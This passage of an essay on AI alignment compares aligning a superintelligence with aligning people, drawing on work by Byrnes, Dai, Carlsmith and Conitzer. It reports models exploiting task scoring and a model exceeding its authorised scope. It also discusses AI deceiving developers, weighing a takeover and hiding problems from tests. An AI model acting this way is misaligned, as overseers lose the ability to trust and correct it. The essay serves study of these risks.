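In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a repair that has no human counterpart. They had AI systems work as alignment researchers, proposing training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities.

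The automated researchers worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the systems hadn't optimised for, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the automated researchers off with human researchers' ideas didn't improve their results.

Nobody can do this for the smoker. A doctor can't adjust all the connections in her brain, test the result, undo the changes if they make her worse at her job, and then give the successful version to everyone else who wants to quit.

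The argument from human failure holds only if every scheme that would work on a superintelligence would also work on people. Retraining already works to some extent on machines but isn't available for people. Its failure to help people is therefore no evidence that it would fail on a superintelligence, and the critics need some other reason to think it would.

A superintelligence may be the harder case. The automated researchers worked on failures that people had already described and found a way to measure. Chen and colleagues' extra tests make it less likely that the models had merely learned to score well, but those tests also measure known kinds of misbehaviour. A system that planned to behave well until it controlled a power grid might pass all of them. And if AI systems design the repairs, someone has to check that those systems are really trying to make the repairs work.

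### Machines that keep learning

Belrose and Pope's case relies heavily on how today's language models work. A model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, so they are using the same system that developers tested. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to be more like brains, learning continually from rewards and planning with a model of the world. Such a system would soon change with use, and the results of earlier tests might no longer apply.

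Controlling what a superintelligence saw would also achieve less, because it could reach new ideas just by thinking. Byrnes points out that a person can sit in bed staring into space and work out something important about string theory.

Belrose and Pope also argue that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because it could rebuild the circuits behind the plan to do something that improves performance. Byrnes replies that a person can have a secret desire for years, and think millions of other thoughts, without her brain overwriting it. He suspects this is because brains edit desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent. If he is right, a brain-like AI could keep a secret plan, but the example doesn't refute what Belrose and Pope say about language models. But even in a language model, a plan that took up very little of the network would barely affect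 performance, so training would do little to remove it.

Byrnes accepts that many of the optimists' claims, and many pessimistic ones, are plausible if developers keep training AI much as they train language models. He also argues that even if someone found an easy method, not everyone would use it. Some people would build a machine that desperately wanted to win a war or make money, and others would do it just to see what happened.

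### Two ways to be very capable

Byrnes gives a more general argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. An AI that can run an innovative company for years or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work, and he thinks only two explanations are realistic.

One is consequentialism, by which he means wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about. Such a system will use any means its search finds. If its goal is for the user to be happy, it may conclude that the surest method is to drug the user by force. If its developers try to teach it that lying is bad, it may instead learn that getting caught lying is bad. According to Byrnes, people who built this kind of system before language models became dominant found that it was ruthless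 unless they made a special effort to prevent this. He says nobody yet knows how to prevent it in a superintelligence.

The other explanation is that language models imitate people. Byrnes thinks the models get nearly all their abilities from learning to predict what people write, and that they aren't ruthless by default because most people aren't. But he doubts that imitation can lead to superintelligence.

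To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. In a comparable position, humans invented language, science and industry without outside help. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks that errors would build up unless the models judged ideas by their consequences, and that judging ideas this way would, over the centuries, dilute what they had learned from people. So either language models remain imitators and a different kind of AI becomes superintelligent, or developers turn language models into consequentialists.

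A commenter found a weakness in this argument. The people who invented science were consequentialists too, and Byrnes himself says their social instincts kept them from being ruthless. A model that picked up something similar by imitating people might keep it while learning to make discoveries. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning now makes up more of language models' training, which makes it less certain that their abilities come mainly from imitation. That isn't entirely reassuring, because Byrnes expects learning from rewards to make AI ruthless.

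If Byrnes is right, an AI starts with a disadvantage that most children don't have. But he is describing what happens unless somebody invents new techniques, and he hopes somebody will.

### Ordinary values in unfamiliar situations

A machine with the motives of a decent person might still be unsafe. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, argues that people have safety problems much like those of AI. An image-recognition system can do well on pictures like those it was trained on and badly on others. Dai suspects that people's values are also sensible only in a small range of situations, and would lead to bad behaviour in many others.

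In one of his examples, you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. You have to decide whether it would be wrong to switch the game off, and whether saving it first makes a difference if you never plan to resume it. It might also matter whether another computer is running an identical copy. Leaving the game on could also be a mistake, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

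Some researchers think people cope better than this suggests, because people can notice that a situation is strange and reason carefully about it. Human reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones in which it evolved. Gut feelings can also stop bad reasoning, for example when someone's theory of society requires killing a whole class of people. Dai agrees that reasoning and gut feelings can check each other, but he points out that both can be wrong in the same direction. He suggests that Nazism and cults succeeded by exploiting this.

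Great power is one unfamiliar situation for which there is a historical record. Autocrats have usually treated their subjects badly, and they often get worse the longer they rule. This may mean that power corrupts ordinary people, but it may also mean that ruthless people are more likely to gain power. Suppose 2% of people have no concern for others, and each of them is 100 times as likely as anyone else to become an autocrat. The proportion of autocrats who never had any concern for others would then be

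(0.02 × 100) / (0.02 × 100 + 0.98) ≈ 0.67.

In that case, we could learn little from the record about what power does to most people. Nobody knows the real number, but if they were only ten times as likely, the proportion would be about 17%, and most of the bad autocrats would have started out with ordinary motives.

Dai's argument shows that human-like values aren't enough to make a superintelligence safe. But a person with the same abilities would face the same unfamiliar situations, so the argument doesn't show that an AI is harder to align than a person. It also applies to the AI's users, whose judgement might fail as the system gave them more power. One alignment researcher replied that this is a different problem from getting an AI to try to do what its users want. The two problems are different, but solving only one could still end badly.

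### Making a person superintelligent

Another option is to start with a person, so that nobody has to give a machine human motives. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026) proposes connecting a human brain to a computer that would greatly increase the person's abilities. She would already have human values and a human reward system, which we know can produce kind people. She could also observe her own mind much better than developers can observe a model's. To reduce the risk of choosing someone cruel, the organisers would look for a long career of helping others, signs of empathy, and good reports from friends and relatives.

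The proposal admits that most people are currently bad at keeping their values stable when they become powerful. It also describes a patient with an electrode in her brain who discovered that pressing a button gave her erotic pleasure and neglected all her obligations to keep pressing it. It argues that better introspection and a better understanding of the brain would help people avoid such traps.

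The smoker's case makes this kind of optimism hard to share, because she can see exactly what is happening to her on Thursday and still asks for a cigarette. Being able to edit her own desires might help if she removed her craving on Sunday. But if she still had the craving on Thursday, she could remove her wish to quit instead.

A commenter on the proposal thought kindness alone was the wrong quality to look for. Someone who became extremely powerful might stay kind in a general way and still decide to use the resources that keep existing people alive to create a larger number of happier people. The commenter would look instead for honesty and a history of keeping promises that required sacrifice and brought no reward. The proposal's defender replied that killing people isn't kind, and that someone whose kindness had grown along with their abilities probably wouldn't do it.

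Enhancing a person would keep the advantage of similarity but lose most of the advantages developers have with machines. Developers couldn't make a thousand copies of the candidate, test each with a different amount of power, and delete the ones that went wrong. The proposal also doesn't yet include a design for a device that would greatly increase someone's intelligence without making her mind harder for her to understand.

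### Refusing the wrong options

Similarity to people matters less if a safe AI doesn't need human values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it matters most that an AI rejects "rogue" options, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown, even if its reasons are very strange. He compares this to image-recognition systems, which make some mistakes no person would but can still be reliable enough to use.

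The agent that controlled two railway switches shows why this could be easier than giving an AI the right goals. It wrongly rated a crash above every other outcome, so the more powerful it became, the more certain a crash was. If it refused to use any setting its controllers hadn't approved, its mistake about crashes would do no harm. But it might try to cause a crash without breaking that rule, perhaps by persuading the controllers to approve the fatal setting. Carlsmith acknowledges this kind of problem.

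He considers four things about an AI that might go rogue: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the rogue action itself, how much it wants to avoid failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. Suppose an AI values its best permitted option at 5, success in seizing power at 20, and failure at −10, and its aversion to trying counts for −8. (The numbers are invented.)

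| Chance of success | Aversion to trying | Value of trying | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | −3 | no |
| 95% | 8 | 10.5 | yes |
| 95% | 20 | −1.5 | no |

A weak AI system may behave well because an attempt to take over the world would probably fail. Once a system is likely to succeed, the risk of failure hardly matters, and its behaviour depends on how content it is and how strongly it objects to taking over. The same is true of people, but few of them ever have a chance of success as high as 95%.

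Carlsmith doesn't think this makes superintelligence safe. Strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in new situations, and developers have to get it right the first time a failure would be catastrophic. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AI that is smarter than people. If developers have to rely on such motives in early systems, he wants them to move on to something better as quickly as possible.

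### What ants would ask for

Even a perfectly willing superintelligence might be hard to instruct. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes that alignment is technically possible and asks what success would look like. He imagines the memoirs of seven people who serve ants under different arrangements.

In one memoir, people kill anteaters and build bridges, as the ants would want, but never study disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies start dying. In another, people are freer to act and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

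A safeguard that allows only actions ants can recognise would prevent anteater farms, but it would also stop people from developing a treatment for a fungus that kills ants. They could only lead an infected ant away from its colony. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything people do, and decides that some of them would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want then, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant.

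A superintelligence could be a harder case than a person because people might never be able to judge what it had done for them. An employee might know far more than his manager, but he can usually explain his options to her. Parents do things for babies that babies can't understand, such as having them vaccinated, but the babies grow up and can then judge for themselves. If human brains stay roughly as they are, as Conitzer assumes, people might never reach that point with a superintelligence.

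How serious this is depends on how far the system surpasses people. A system somewhat better than the best human experts at everything could probably explain its plans, with enough time and patience. Conitzer thinks many alignment researchers have a system like this in mind, or one that is superhuman only in certain ways, and he doesn't dismiss their work. But he sees no good reason to be confident that people could learn to understand everything important. He cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively a century after its discovery.

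### Models that know what the user meant

Researchers can't yet test a superintelligence, but they can test whether a model that recognises an intention will act on it. In 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found leading models exploiting the scoring of its programming tasks instead of doing the work. When METR questioned them, the models could recognise that the user hadn't wanted this. METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol adds to the evidence of such behaviour. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

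These models resemble the call-centre employee who hangs up on callers to improve his score. If they can say what the user meant, teaching them more about what users mean is unlikely to be enough. But a model that gives the right answer when asked may not have been considering the question while it worked. People in a hurry also do things they would recognise as wrong if a colleague pointed them out. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence on this point, because a model can exceed its authority by misunderstanding what it is allowed to do.

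Carlsmith adds that when models have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as completing a task, rather than truly alien ones. He warns that this could change quickly. He also complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it's easy.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply to Belrose and Pope, defends the pessimists on this point with an analogy. Someone who trained squirrels to reproduce might be pleased with the results. But ordinary squirrels wouldn't invent birth control even if cleverer ones would, so the fact that they haven't invented it is no evidence about what cleverer squirrels would do.

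Both sides can be partly right, because the value of a test depends on what each theory predicted. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods would produce an aligned superintelligence. If the methods would succeed, she expects a present model to pass a certain test 95% of the time. The table shows how the result should change her 50% estimate, depending on how often she expects a pass if the methods would fail.

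| Expected pass rate if current methods would fail on a superintelligence | Chance that they would work, after a pass | Chance that they would work, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |

If both theories predict that present models will usually behave well, good behaviour is weak evidence and bad behaviour is considerably stronger evidence. So it can be fair to count bad behaviour more heavily. But bad behaviour matters less if developers know how to fix its cause, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that they sometimes do.

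The tests also depend on developers having more power than the model, which may not last. OpenAI could shelve its model because the tests had revealed a problem and the company still controlled its release. A superintelligence that recognised the tests might hide the problem, and one that had already escaped its developers' control would not need them to release it.
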